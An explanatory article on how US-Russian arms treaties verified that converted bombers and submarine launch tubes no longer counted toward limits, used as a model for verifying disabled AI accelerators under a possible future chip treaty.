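# Showing that a converted weapon or a disabled AI chip no longer counts under a treaty limit

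## What does it mean to take a converted weapon, or a disabled AI chip, out of a count?

Treaties between the United States and Russia limited long-range nuclear weapons largely by counting the bombers and missile launchers that deliver them. An owner could remove a weapon from the count by destroying it or by altering it so that it lost the capability the treaty limited. The United States altered part of its B-52H bomber fleet for this purpose. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* identifies aircraft 61-1021 as the first to be converted, under a plan covering 30 operational and 12 non-operational B-52s. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, technicians took out the switch that enables nuclear codes and its interconnection box, fitted an inhibitor plate, removed cable connectors and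 capped the loose bundles of wire. The aircraft could still fly and drop conventional bombs.

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Suppose a treaty limited how many a country could hold, and an owner altered one so that it could no longer help train a large model but could still run a small one. The owner would want that chip taken out of the count, for the same reason the Air Force wanted its B-52s taken out. The other side would want to know that the alteration was real and would last.

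### What the arms treaties counted

A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can carry weapons to another continent. A launcher is the device that holds and fires a missile: a silo in the ground, a tube in a submarine, or a truck with a frame that tips the missile upright. Warheads are smaller, more numerous and easier to hide than either, so the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, 1991) did not count them directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The numbers for bombers were set by convention, so a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

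New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, kept the approach and lowered the limits. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, with no more than 700 deployed, and up to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side now counted the warheads actually loaded on its deployed missiles, but still counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead.

Under these rules, a weapon counted based on what it could do, regardless of how its owner used it. The United States had 100 silos that had been empty since 2005 or 2008, but they still counted under START because nobody had destroyed them. The B-1 bomber also counted, although it no longer carried nuclear weapons. So did four submarines that the Navy had refitted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because their missile compartments were still in place, START counted each one as carrying 24 ballistic missiles with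 eight warheads apiece, for a total of 768 warheads that were not on board. To take a weapon out of the count, the owner had to physically change it in a way the treaty recognized, not just promise to use it for something else.

Each side could check the other with national technical means and on-site inspections. National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, chiefly satellites, which it can use without entering the other country. Ten times a year under New START, a team could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile or bomber, and then choose one missile or three bombers at random to check against the list. Inspectors could also read each weapon's unique identifier, usually the factory serial number, and look it up in a shared database. They never counted the whole force. The scheme relied on deterrence, since a side that put an extra warhead on a missile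 risked having that missile picked.

### Elimination and conversion

Elimination means destroying a counted item, or making it useless for any purpose, under agreed procedures. Under START, an owner eliminated a silo by digging it out to a depth of eight meters or blowing it up to a depth of six. To eliminate a bomber, workers cut off the tail, separated the wings and then cut the fuselage in two. The tail and fuselage cuts had to be at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. New START required only one cut to a bomber, through the fuselage or at a wing or tail.

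Conversion means altering an item so that it loses the capability that made it count under the limit but can still be used for something else. Under New START, the owner of a bomber could modify either its weapons bays and external attachment points or the launcher assemblies that hold the weapons, so that none of them could take nuclear arms. The owner could also devise its own procedure. The treaty required a converted bomber to be distinguishable from a nuclear one of the same type.

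Owners prefer conversion because the object keeps some of its value. *Air Force Converts First B-52 Bomber from Nuclear to Conventional-Only Capability* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reports the Air Force's announcement of the first B-52 conversion, which described a process that "preserves the full conventional capabilities of the B-52". The 12 aircraft in storage were on the list because conversion would spare them from destruction under the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Select B-52s Enter Denuclearization*. The benefit was even greater for submarines, because START had in effect required the United States to wreck a submarine to remove its tubes from the count, while New START let the Navy disable four of the 24 tubes on a submarine and keep the other 20 in nuclear service.

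The owner of a converted weapon may also be able to change it back, which the other side likes much less. Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024) gives the service's estimate for about 30 aircraft, or roughly $150,000 each, a trivial sum for a strategic bomber. An owner who has cut a bomber's fuselage in half cannot restore it. Every rule on conversion has to deal with the risk that the more useful the object remains, the more of its old capability the owner can restore.

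The commercial incentive to convert would be strong for chips as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 NVIDIA H100 accelerators at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. A company with tens of thousands of these chips would much rather give up one use of them than destroy them.

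### The parts of an accelerator

The capability the owner would have to give up depends on which part of the accelerator supplies it. The H100's parts are the most useful to understand because the chip, though no longer new, has become the standard unit for counting others.

The processor die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, so it gives the chip its calculating speed. An H100's die has 80 billion transistors, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's specification page, *H100*. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which the die does in circuits called tensor cores. An H100 has 528 of them, four in each of 132 identical blocks.

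High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory beside the die that holds the model's numbers and delivers them to the tensor cores. The main version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, which the die can read at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The tensor cores can do 989 trillion operations per second, so a program must do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches to keep them fully busy. With much slower memory, the die would have the same rated speed but seldom reach it.

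The package joins the die and the memory stacks into one component, and the short, dense wiring between them makes this rate of transfer possible. The board beneath the package supplies power, up to 700 watts for an H100, and holds the connectors to the rest of the system.

Links to other chips matter most for large models. A model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold. Training needs several times as much again for its working data. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The H100's fast links move 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, several times what its ordinary connection to the host computer can carry. Without these links, the chip can still calculate quickly on its own, but it works poorly in a large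 cluster.

Firmware is the low-level software on the chip's own controllers. It applies settings for the chip's other parts, such as the clock speed, the power limit and which links are switched on, but does none of the model's arithmetic. Some settings are permanent because they are stored in fuses, elements on the die that the manufacturer can program only once, while others last until somebody loads different firmware.

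An owner could make an accelerator unfit for large-scale training by disabling its tensor cores, removing memory or interconnects, or installing firmware that limits the chip's performance.

### How much one chip counts for

A treaty could simply count chips, but chips differ far more in power than bombers do, and a plain count would invite owners to build fewer and bigger ones. Export regulators met the opposite trick. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the American rule changes of October 2023 as a response to workarounds in which buyers used a larger number of smaller chips to match one restricted chip. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), introduced a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

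TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to handle.

The technical reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's speed from its hardware. Each tensor core completes 1,024 operations per clock tick, so 528 cores complete 540,672. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, the chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast but each number is half as long, so the TPP is practically the same.

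Sales literature often gives double the speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, by assuming a model in which half the values are zeros that the chip can skip. The hardware does no extra arithmetic, and the TPP of 15,824 is based on the lower figure.

One H100-equivalent is computing capacity with a TPP of 15,824. The version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot performs about 756 trillion operations per second. That gives it a TPP of roughly 12,100, so it counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That limit would allow 16 full H100s or 20 of the slower cards.

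TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. NVIDIA's H200 has more and faster memory than the earlier H100, with 141 gigabytes at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, but their TPPs differ only by rounding. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the H200's TPP as 15,832. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule easing the review of some chip exports to China. The rule sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

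If an owner permanently shuts down half the tensor cores in an H100, its TPP falls by half and it should count as 0.5 H100-equivalents. If the owner instead removes every fast link, the chip may be far less useful for training a large model, but its TPP is still 15,824. A treaty that counted only in H100-equivalents would therefore give full credit for disabling circuits inside the die, which an inspector could not see, and no credit for removing the links, which an inspector might be able to see. The drafters would need a separate rule for converted chips, much as New START had one for bombers.

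### What an inspector can see

An inspector can look into a bomb bay and photograph the space where the racks for nuclear weapons are missing, and replacing them takes parts, tools and time. A chip that has lost capability may show no outward sign of it. For example, the full design of the H100's die has 144 of the blocks that contain tensor cores, but the product runs with 132. An inspector cannot tell from the outside of the package that 12 blocks are out of use, or which ones.

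A slow result on a test program shows only that the chip is slow under its present settings. An accelerator whose circuits are permanently off can get exactly the same score as one that would speed up with different firmware. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not how the chips inside it are configured. There would also be more chips to check than there were weapons under New START, which allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. Scher and colleagues estimate that frontier AI development takes thousands of chips.

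Converted weapons and disabled chips differ less than the bomb bay example suggests. On the B-52, the Air Force mostly changed a switch, a box and some wiring, which is closer to disabling a circuit than to sawing off a wing. Arms inspectors had therefore begun to face the problem that disabled chips pose before anyone proposed a limit on chips.

No treaty now limits AI chips. American export rules restrict who may buy them but don't cap how many each side holds. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US and China would begin talks by November. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent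 says* (2026). But the summit brought no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist. New START, the nuclear model for such a limit, expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way to replace it.

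## What did the arms treaties require a converted bomber or launcher to show?

Between 1979 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed four treaties with rules for removing a bomber or launcher from a limit without scrapping it. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II, 1979) required a converted bomber to have "functionally related observable differences", often shortened to FRODs. START I (1991) replaced that phrase with a newly defined term, "distinguishable", which START II (1993) and New START (2010) also used. SALT II and START II never entered into force.

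### SALT II

SALT II counted every bomber of a listed type toward a ceiling of 2,400 strategic weapons, due to fall to 2,250 in 1981. The treaty text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), lists the B-52 and B-1 as American heavy bombers. The Soviet ones were the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bear and the Bison.

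Counting bombers by type meant neither side had to learn what any one aircraft carried, but it could also have included tankers and patrol planes that shared a bomber's airframe. Under the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II, aircraft of a heavy bomber type did not count if they had functionally related observable differences that "indicate that they cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". A common understanding attached to the statement defined such differences.

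A *difference* had to be a physical one between the converted aircraft and bombers of the same type that counted toward the limit. The owner's statement that an aircraft now served as a tanker was not enough.

*Observable* meant verifiable by national technical means, chiefly satellites, because SALT II gave neither side the right to send inspectors. In the treaty text published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, Article XV forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The owner could also take "cooperative measures" to make the difference easier to see.

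*Functionally related* meant that the visible feature had to bear on whether the aircraft could perform its mission. A red stripe along the fuselage would not qualify, because a satellite could photograph it but the bomber could still drop bombs. START I later allowed a conversion that met this test. Under its Conversion or Elimination Protocol (US State Department, 1996), an owner could turn a bomber into a ground trainer by removing at least a third of each wing or the entire tail fin. A satellite can photograph the shortened wings, which also prevent the aircraft from flying to a target.

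In one case, SALT II accepted a visible difference that didn't have to relate to the bomber's function. Within its overall ceiling, the treaty set a lower one of 1,320 that covered launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers. (A cruise missile is a pilotless weapon that flies on wings like a small aircraft.) A future type of bomber would have needed functionally related differences to stay out of the cruise-missile group, but "externally observable differences" were enough for the B-52, B-1, Bear and Bison.

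The US Air Force marked its cruise-missile B-52Gs with a curved fairing where the wing meets the fuselage. Satellites could see the fairing, but it played no part in carrying the missiles, and its absence from another B-52 did not prevent crews from mounting missiles on that aircraft. The risk from this weaker standard was limited because every B-52 counted toward the overall ceiling anyway, and the fairing determined only whether the aircraft also counted toward the lower ceiling.

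The requirements differed among Soviet aircraft built on bomber airframes. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Bison tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The Tu-142, a submarine-hunting version of the Bear, needed no such differences. The Fifth Agreed Statement classified it, in its current configuration, as a different type of aircraft and added that this set no precedent.

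For a few awkward cases, the negotiators listed the exempt aircraft instead of testing what they could do. The official American analysis of START I, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, describes the Tu-142 as essentially identical in design to the Tu-95 bomber. START I nevertheless exempted the Tu-142 by name again, along with 37 naval reconnaissance Bears. A separate agreed statement covered three Bisons that carried oversized cargo for the Soviet space shuttle.

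SALT II gave less guidance on missile launchers. A launcher that had held or fired an intercontinental missile counted, and so did every other launcher of its type. Among launchers converted after the treaty took effect, those for multiple-warhead missiles had to look different on the outside from those for single-warhead missiles.

Article VI of SALT II counted weapons even while they were in storage, under repair or being converted. A weapon stopped counting only when its owner dismantled or destroyed it, or removed it from the count under procedures that the two sides had yet to agree on. The treaty therefore set a standard of evidence for bombers but did not specify how an owner would meet it.

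### START I

START I specified the conversion steps and changed the standard. It defined "distinguishable" as "different on the basis of the totality of functional differences and external differences". The other side had to be able to observe those differences by national technical means or, if it found that inconclusive, during an inspection. SALT II had used "distinguishable" in a few places, but only in its everyday sense.

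The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* gives the official American reading of the definition. Two items always had to differ in function, because a functional difference is what makes them truly different. Negotiators accepted that this difference might be inside the item and invisible from outside, in which case the owner also had to add an external difference. Inspectors had to be able to see the external difference, but the owner did not have to make it large enough for a satellite to detect or park the aircraft where a satellite could see it.

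START I's rule is the closest the treaties came to the problem of a disabled AI chip. Under that rule, a chip's owner would have to remove the capability and also provide a sign that it was gone, because the sign alone would not be enough.

Each country chose the distinguishing features of its own aircraft. Soviet negotiators claimed that the American features would be inadequate, and on July 21, 1991, ten days before the signing, the US side stated for the record that each country had a responsibility to pick "meaningful" ones. A side that found the other's features insufficient could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties discussed how the treaty was working, but could not reject the features on its own.

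The two sides also disagreed about what a difference between aircraft had to show. START I categorized bombers by the weapons they were "equipped" or "not equipped" for. Soviet negotiators wanted "not equipped" to mean that an aircraft could not be equipped with the weapon in question. The parties agreed to reject that reading, so the phrase described only the aircraft's current state, not what might be fitted to it later. SALT II had been stricter on paper, since it exempted an aircraft from the count only if its features indicated that it could not perform the relevant mission.

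The conversion procedures did use the language of incapability, but they applied it to particular parts of the aircraft. How much an owner had to alter depended on the category it wanted the bomber to enter:

| New category | What the owner had to make incapable of carrying the weapons | Warheads counted for a US bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, but without long-range cruise missiles | Weapons bays and external attachment joints for those missiles | 1 instead of 10 |
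| Non-nuclear | Bays and joints for all nuclear weapons | 0 |
| Trainer, or unarmed tanker, reconnaissance or jamming aircraft | Bays and joints for all air-to-surface weapons | 0 |

The figure of ten comes from START I's counting rules, as published by the Federation of American Scientists. It applied to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Trainers and the unarmed aircraft, which the treaty called "former heavy bombers", no longer counted toward the main ceilings but stayed under a separate limit.

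A party converted a bomber at a facility it had declared to the other party. It was then not allowed to fly the bomber and had to move it directly to a viewing site and notify the other party, presumably so that nobody could undo the work or substitute another aircraft on the way. The other party had 20 days from the bomber's arrival to inspect it. The leader of the inspection team and an escort from the host country then signed a factual report of what the team had observed.

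A converted bomber changed category when the inspection ended, or when the 20 days passed without one. The change did not depend on the inspectors being satisfied. A bomber being destroyed left the count sooner, as soon as workers had severed its tail, even though they still had to cut the wings and fuselage. The wreckage then lay in the open for up to 90 days. A cut through an airframe is easy to see from orbit and practically irreversible, so under START I the aircraft could leave the count before the other side checked.

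Submarines had no equivalent of the bomber procedures. To remove launch tubes from the count, the owner had to take out the submarine's whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the parts of the hull they passed through. The submarine could return to sea only after the owner filled the gap with a section that had no missile tubes. The rebuilt vessel had to look different in satellite images, and it could have no vertical tube wide enough for that country's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. The limit on tube width was an unusually clear test of capability, because a tube narrower than a missile cannot hold it.

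### Covers, measurements and decals

The commission's records show what counted as a difference once inspectors began visiting bases. According to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2002), a question arose in May 1996 about some B-52Hs with two extra attachment joints under the wing. The United States explained that the joints supported a pylon for electronic instruments and could not take a cruise-missile pylon. It offered to let inspectors measure the distance between the joints, which could settle the question because a pylon fits only joints with the right spacing. A similar question arose about a third joint under each wing of the Russian Bear-H16. The parties settled it with a statement that Russia did not use the joint, and did not intend to use it, for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

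Marks that did not affect how a weapon worked also played a minor role. The Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles had first stages with the same appearance and dimensions. The United States put permanent decals with the Roman numerals II and III on the motor cases, which inspectors could use to check the number of stages at a site against the declared number. It put similar decals on its 26 remaining Minuteman I first stages, but Russia still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The American delegation replied that the disagreement had no practical effect because START I did not limit the number of either missile in storage.

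A decal is easy to peel off and replace, but that matters much less when an extra missile of the other kind would not breach a limit. The same document contains no case in which a decal alone was enough to stop a weapon counting toward a limit.

Conventional weapons that looked the same as nuclear ones could be counted as nuclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* reports that the conventional version of the Air Force's air-launched cruise missile counted under START because it looked identical to the nuclear version from the outside. A Pentagon official told the magazine that this complicated one option for the B-52 fleet. If the Air Force declared that each bomber carried only six weapons, so that fewer warheads counted against the treaty limit, each bomber could carry only six of the conventional missiles too, although it had room for 20.

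### START II

START II would have relaxed the physical requirements for some bombers. Its Article IV let each side "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without START I's conversion procedures, provided the aircraft had never been equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The owner had to base them apart from nuclear bombers, use them only for non-nuclear missions and keep their crews out of nuclear training. The bombers also had to have differences visible to both satellites and inspectors, but these did not have to disable anything. The owner could later return a bomber to its nuclear role, but could not then reorient it again.

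The arrangement relied on basing and crew training as well as hardware. Keeping the bombers at separate bases, with crews not trained for nuclear missions, would have made a secret return to nuclear service slower and more conspicuous, but the aircraft would have kept their nuclear capability. START II was stricter about Russia's largest missile, the SS-18. The official American analysis, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the complete elimination of these missiles and the elimination or conversion of their launchers.

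### New START

New START went back to requiring physical incapability but gave the owner much more freedom over how to achieve it. It kept the term "distinguishable" for items that can be told apart by external and functional differences, seen remotely or during inspection. The conversion rules are in Part Three of its Protocol, and the official American commentary, published as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA* (for "article-by-article analysis"), explains how the United States understood them.

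A converted launcher had to be unable to launch ballistic missiles, and a converted bomber had to be unable to use nuclear weapons. The owner also had to convert them in a way that let the other party confirm the result. Russia later argued that the American conversions of B-52H bombers and Trident missile tubes did not meet these conditions.

One of the two listed procedures for bombers dealt with the weapons bays and external attachments. START I used the term attachment "joints" for the exact points where a pylon meets the aircraft. New START's drafters chose the broader word "attachments" so that an owner could alter another part of the fitting and leave the joint unchanged.

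START I had offered only elimination for submarines, but an owner could now convert the launch tubes one at a time or all together. The Protocol again listed two procedures.

Under New START, the owner could devise its own conversion procedure for submarines as well as bombers. It had to notify the other side at least 30 days before a conversion, but could wait until five days after starting work to describe a new method. If the other side had questions, the two would discuss them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to the START I body. The owner might have to demonstrate the method there with diagrams, drawings and photographs, or on site if both sides agreed. It could keep using the method in the meantime.

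An owner had to follow the listed elimination procedure to destroy submarine tubes. It could devise its own procedure for disabling them, even though disabled tubes stayed on the submarine and their condition was harder to judge from outside.

New START required an owner to exhibit the first converted item of each type to the other side on site, whether the owner had used a listed procedure or its own. The exhibition established the distinguishing features that inspectors would look for on later conversions of the same type. For each later conversion, the owner had to keep the item available for 30 days, either at a viewing site without flying it if it was a bomber, or at its base if it was a submarine.

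### The B-1B, step by step

The B-1B lost its nuclear role in two stages. The first removed only its potential to carry long-range cruise missiles outside the fuselage. The two governments set requirements for the aircraft in letters they exchanged when they signed START I in July 1991. The United States fixed covers over the joints where the external pylons attach, and by December 1995 it had made every deployed B-1B available for inspection.

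In May 1996 the American delegation told the commission that engineers had found design deficiencies in the covering process that raised safety concerns. The Air Force would replace the covers on the whole operational fleet with more strongly bonded ones, which would take about six months. The new covers would have no soft sealant around the edge, and a drain hole in the circular cover would stay open. The delegation said these details would be "clearly visible to future inspection teams".

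START I counted a B-1B as one warhead, but it could have counted as ten if classed as a cruise-missile bomber. A bonded cover blocks an attachment joint without destroying it. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian study from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, objected that 93 B-1Bs assigned to conventional missions still had their attachment joints and nuclear weapons guidance equipment.

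The second stage removed the remaining nuclear capability. Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, who managed B-1 avionics at Air Force Global Strike Command, described the work in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017). Technicians modified the external hard points so that nuclear pylons could never be attached. In the weapons bays, they cut and removed the wire bundles needed to arm nuclear weapons. Finally, they destroyed the pylons.

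Each of the three steps blocked a different way of returning the aircraft to a nuclear role. Carrying nuclear weapons outside the aircraft required both usable hard points and pylons, so the Air Force would have had to repair the hard points and build new pylons. The bays could still hold bombs, as the conventional mission required, but the aircraft could not arm a nuclear bomb without the wiring. Cutting the wiring was probably the easiest step to reverse, since it did not change the aircraft's structure. Hudson's account does not give the time or cost of reversing any of the steps.

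The Air Force began this work under START I, and New START set out how the other side would confirm it. An agreed statement required the United States to exhibit a converted B-1B. Its distinguishing features were then listed in the treaty database, under the non-nuclear version only, so that inspectors could check any B-1B declared as converted against them. All three changes were on the underside of the aircraft, inside its bays or on equipment that no longer existed, and an inspector had to stand beside the aircraft to see them.

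A deployed B-1B counted as one toward each of New START's three limits. Converting it removed it from all three counts, and the Air Force kept a working bomber.

### From satellites to inspectors

SALT II had to rely on features visible to satellites, which suited large changes to an airframe. START I allowed the decisive change to be inside the aircraft if an inspector could see an external sign of it. Under New START, a country could devise a small alteration, show it to the other side once, and then let the other side inspect each later aircraft or submarine up close.

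Satellites could still help confirm that a weapon had been destroyed. Under New START, an owner that cut up a bomber left the pieces in the open for 60 days, and the other side could confirm the result without a visit. A submarine whose launch tubes had been eliminated also stayed in view for 60 days. If the chassis of a destroyed mobile launcher remained at a declared base, the owner had to paint it so that it looked different from a working launcher in satellite images. The paint didn't affect what the vehicle could do, but it was acceptable as a mark because the owner had already carried out the full elimination procedure, which inspectors had the right to check.

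Inspectors instead had 30 days of access to converted bombers and submarines, because the parts that mattered were too small or too well hidden for a satellite to see. In Inside Defense's *START Compliance*, Rose Gottemoeller, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, described New START's bomber inspections as very intrusive and said they allowed inspectors to check objects inside a bomb bay with radiation detectors. A detector can help show that an object in the bay is not nuclear, but inspectors still have to examine the wiring and attachments to determine whether the bay could carry a nuclear weapon later.

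The move to close inspection let owners keep far more of the weapon's value, but it made the evidence harder to recheck. A satellite can photograph a severed wing again on any clear day, but checking that a B-1B's arming wires are still missing requires sending another team to the base.

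## Did the other side accept the evidence of conversion?

Russia never accepted the evidence of American conversions under New START. On February 5, 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect, the Russian government announced that Russia had met them and objected to the way the United States had done so. The American total left out 56 converted submarine launch tubes and 41 converted B-52H bombers, and Russia said it could not confirm that the work had made them incapable of nuclear use. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute, which was still unresolved when the treaty expired in February 2026.

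### Why 97 launchers mattered

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave the figures of 56 and 41 in a statement that TASS reported on February 27, 2018. According to U.S. government data for March 1, 2019, the American total of launchers and bombers was 800, the New START limit, including 454 missile silos and 280 submarine tubes. Counting the 97 disputed items would have raised the total to 897.

Converting some launchers let the United States keep others under the treaty limit. The analyst Hans Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, noted that the Air Force had emptied 50 silos but kept them ready to take a missile again. Those silos still counted toward the limit. If the converted tubes and bombers had counted too, the United States would have had to give up 97 other launchers, and destroying all 50 empty silos would have achieved only about half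 of that reduction.

The tubes could also add a lot of firepower. Kristensen estimated that 240 fully loaded Trident II missiles could carry nearly 2,000 warheads, or about eight each, so another 56 missiles could carry roughly 450. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, nevertheless doubted that the tubes made much military difference, because the United States could already add a great many warheads to its deployed missiles.

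### What the Navy and the Air Force changed

Each of the 14 Ohio-class submarines was built with 24 launch tubes. A gas generator supplies the pressure that pushes a Trident II missile out of its tube. In April 2018 Podvig reported that, as he understood it, the Navy had removed the gas generators from four tubes on each submarine and bolted the tube covers shut. But the Navy had not made the tubes narrower or shorter, so a Trident would still fit inside.

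The Navy began this work after September 2016, more than five years into the treaty, and Kristensen found that it had finished by September 2017. Russian inspectors examined the changes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019).

The Air Force converted its 41 bombers between September 2015 and early 2017, mainly by removing or blocking parts of the circuit that enables nuclear weapons. By the end of 2015 it had shown the first of them to Russian inspectors. Three years later, in an unsigned letter to American lawmakers, Russian officials wrote that the inspectors had been "unable to verify" at this exhibition that the procedures met the treaty's requirement. The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable* (2024) quotes the passage.

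Podvig lacked details of the bomber work but thought the main issue was a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. An inspector can see whether the socket is there, but it is harder to verify that the equipment behind it is gone.

The converted B-52Hs also look different from the outside, because they now lack the prominent antenna that nuclear-capable B-52Hs have on each side of the rear fuselage. Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, told an Air Force conference that the change would be "outboard visible", so that observers could tell which aircraft the service had modified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The missing antennas show which aircraft the Air Force treats as converted, but they can't prove that technicians removed the code switch, because the Air Force could remove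 the antennas and leave the switch in place.

### The two governments' arguments

Russian officials argued that the United States could reverse the changes and that Russia could not confirm their result. They said the Air Force might put the missing switch and box back and quickly return a bomber to nuclear service. Russia had attended an exhibition of only one converted bomber, and its officials said it was hard to verify that the other 40 had received the same modifications.

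The United States answered that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty lasted, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes and bombers remained converted.

The American reading fits the text, which required an owner to make the weapon incapable but did not specify for how long. Soviet negotiators had lost a similar argument over START I, when they wanted "not equipped" to mean that an aircraft could not be equipped later. But New START also required the owner to convert a weapon in a way that let the other party confirm the result. The American argument that the text did not require irreversibility therefore did not address a complaint about confirmation.

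The United States offered a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to return the converted B-52Hs to their earlier configuration, and a closer look at the steel plate that sealed the launch tubes. In its letter, Russia called these offers a step in the right direction but not enough, and asked for "additional measures". *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (Pawlyk, 2019) reports that Russian officials said they were open to further inspections before any talks on revising the treaty.

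The declaration of intent fell short because it was a promise about future conduct, and the treaties had always required a physical change so that neither side had to rely on such a promise. The offer of a closer look at the plate fell short because it would have helped inspectors confirm that the tube was sealed but would not have made the plate any harder to unbolt.

Podvig reported that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that would set out their differences without resolving them, but they did not issue one.

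### Podvig's reading of the treaty, and his revision

Podvig first concluded that Russia probably had a point. The treaty gave Russia the right to confirm the result of a conversion, and he took this to mean that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. As he understood it, the United States did not dispute that the Navy could refit a gas generator and unbolt a cover. He therefore thought it more appropriate to treat the tube as an empty launcher, which counted toward the limit of 800. He suggested that the Navy pour concrete into the tubes, or do something similar, if it wanted to exclude them from the count.

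Podvig also noticed a gap in the procedure for settling doubts. If a conversion method was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it to the other party, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to be convincing. The weapon would be removed from the count afterward even if the inspectors were not persuaded.

On April 18, 2018, Podvig added an update after a reader pointed him to the list of conversion procedures in the treaty's Protocol. An owner could convert a submarine tube by "any of the procedures" on that list. One was to reduce the tube's height or diameter, as concrete would, until the tube could no longer hold the smallest submarine-launched missile the country deployed. Another was to remove a component such as the gas generator. On this reading, the Navy had used a method that both governments had written into the treaty. Podvig conceded that Russia's case might be weaker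 than he had thought, but he still believed it had some merit.

His revision helps the American case on the submarines more than on the bombers. The listed bomber procedures covered weapons bays, external attachments and launcher assemblies, while much of the B-52H work that Russia described was on the arming circuits. That makes it harder to argue that Russia had approved the method in advance.

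A commenter on Podvig's site raised a different problem with the submarine list. The commenter wrote that the launch tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have no gas generators, and asked what Russia would have to remove from them. Podvig replied that it would have to remove something, and explained that the negotiators had wanted conversion to be simple and inexpensive. Russia itself had complained about the cost of the START I procedures. The cheaper method it wanted was also easier to reverse, and by 2018 Russia was objecting that conversions could be reversed.

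Another reader asked what Russia could do if it believed the United States was over the limit. Podvig could think of nothing except getting Russia to agree that the procedure was acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* notes that the American government's 2020 compliance report found both countries in full compliance with New START. In that report, however, the United States was judging its own conversions.

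### How seriously to take the complaint

Russia had reasons to press the issue that were unrelated to the technical details of conversion. In the same letter, its officials argued that three of its new weapons were outside the treaty: the Avangard hypersonic glider, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. They said American concerns about these weapons had far less to do with the treaty than the converted bombers and tubes did. The War Zone suggested that Russia was using the conversion dispute to make its own possible violations look less serious.

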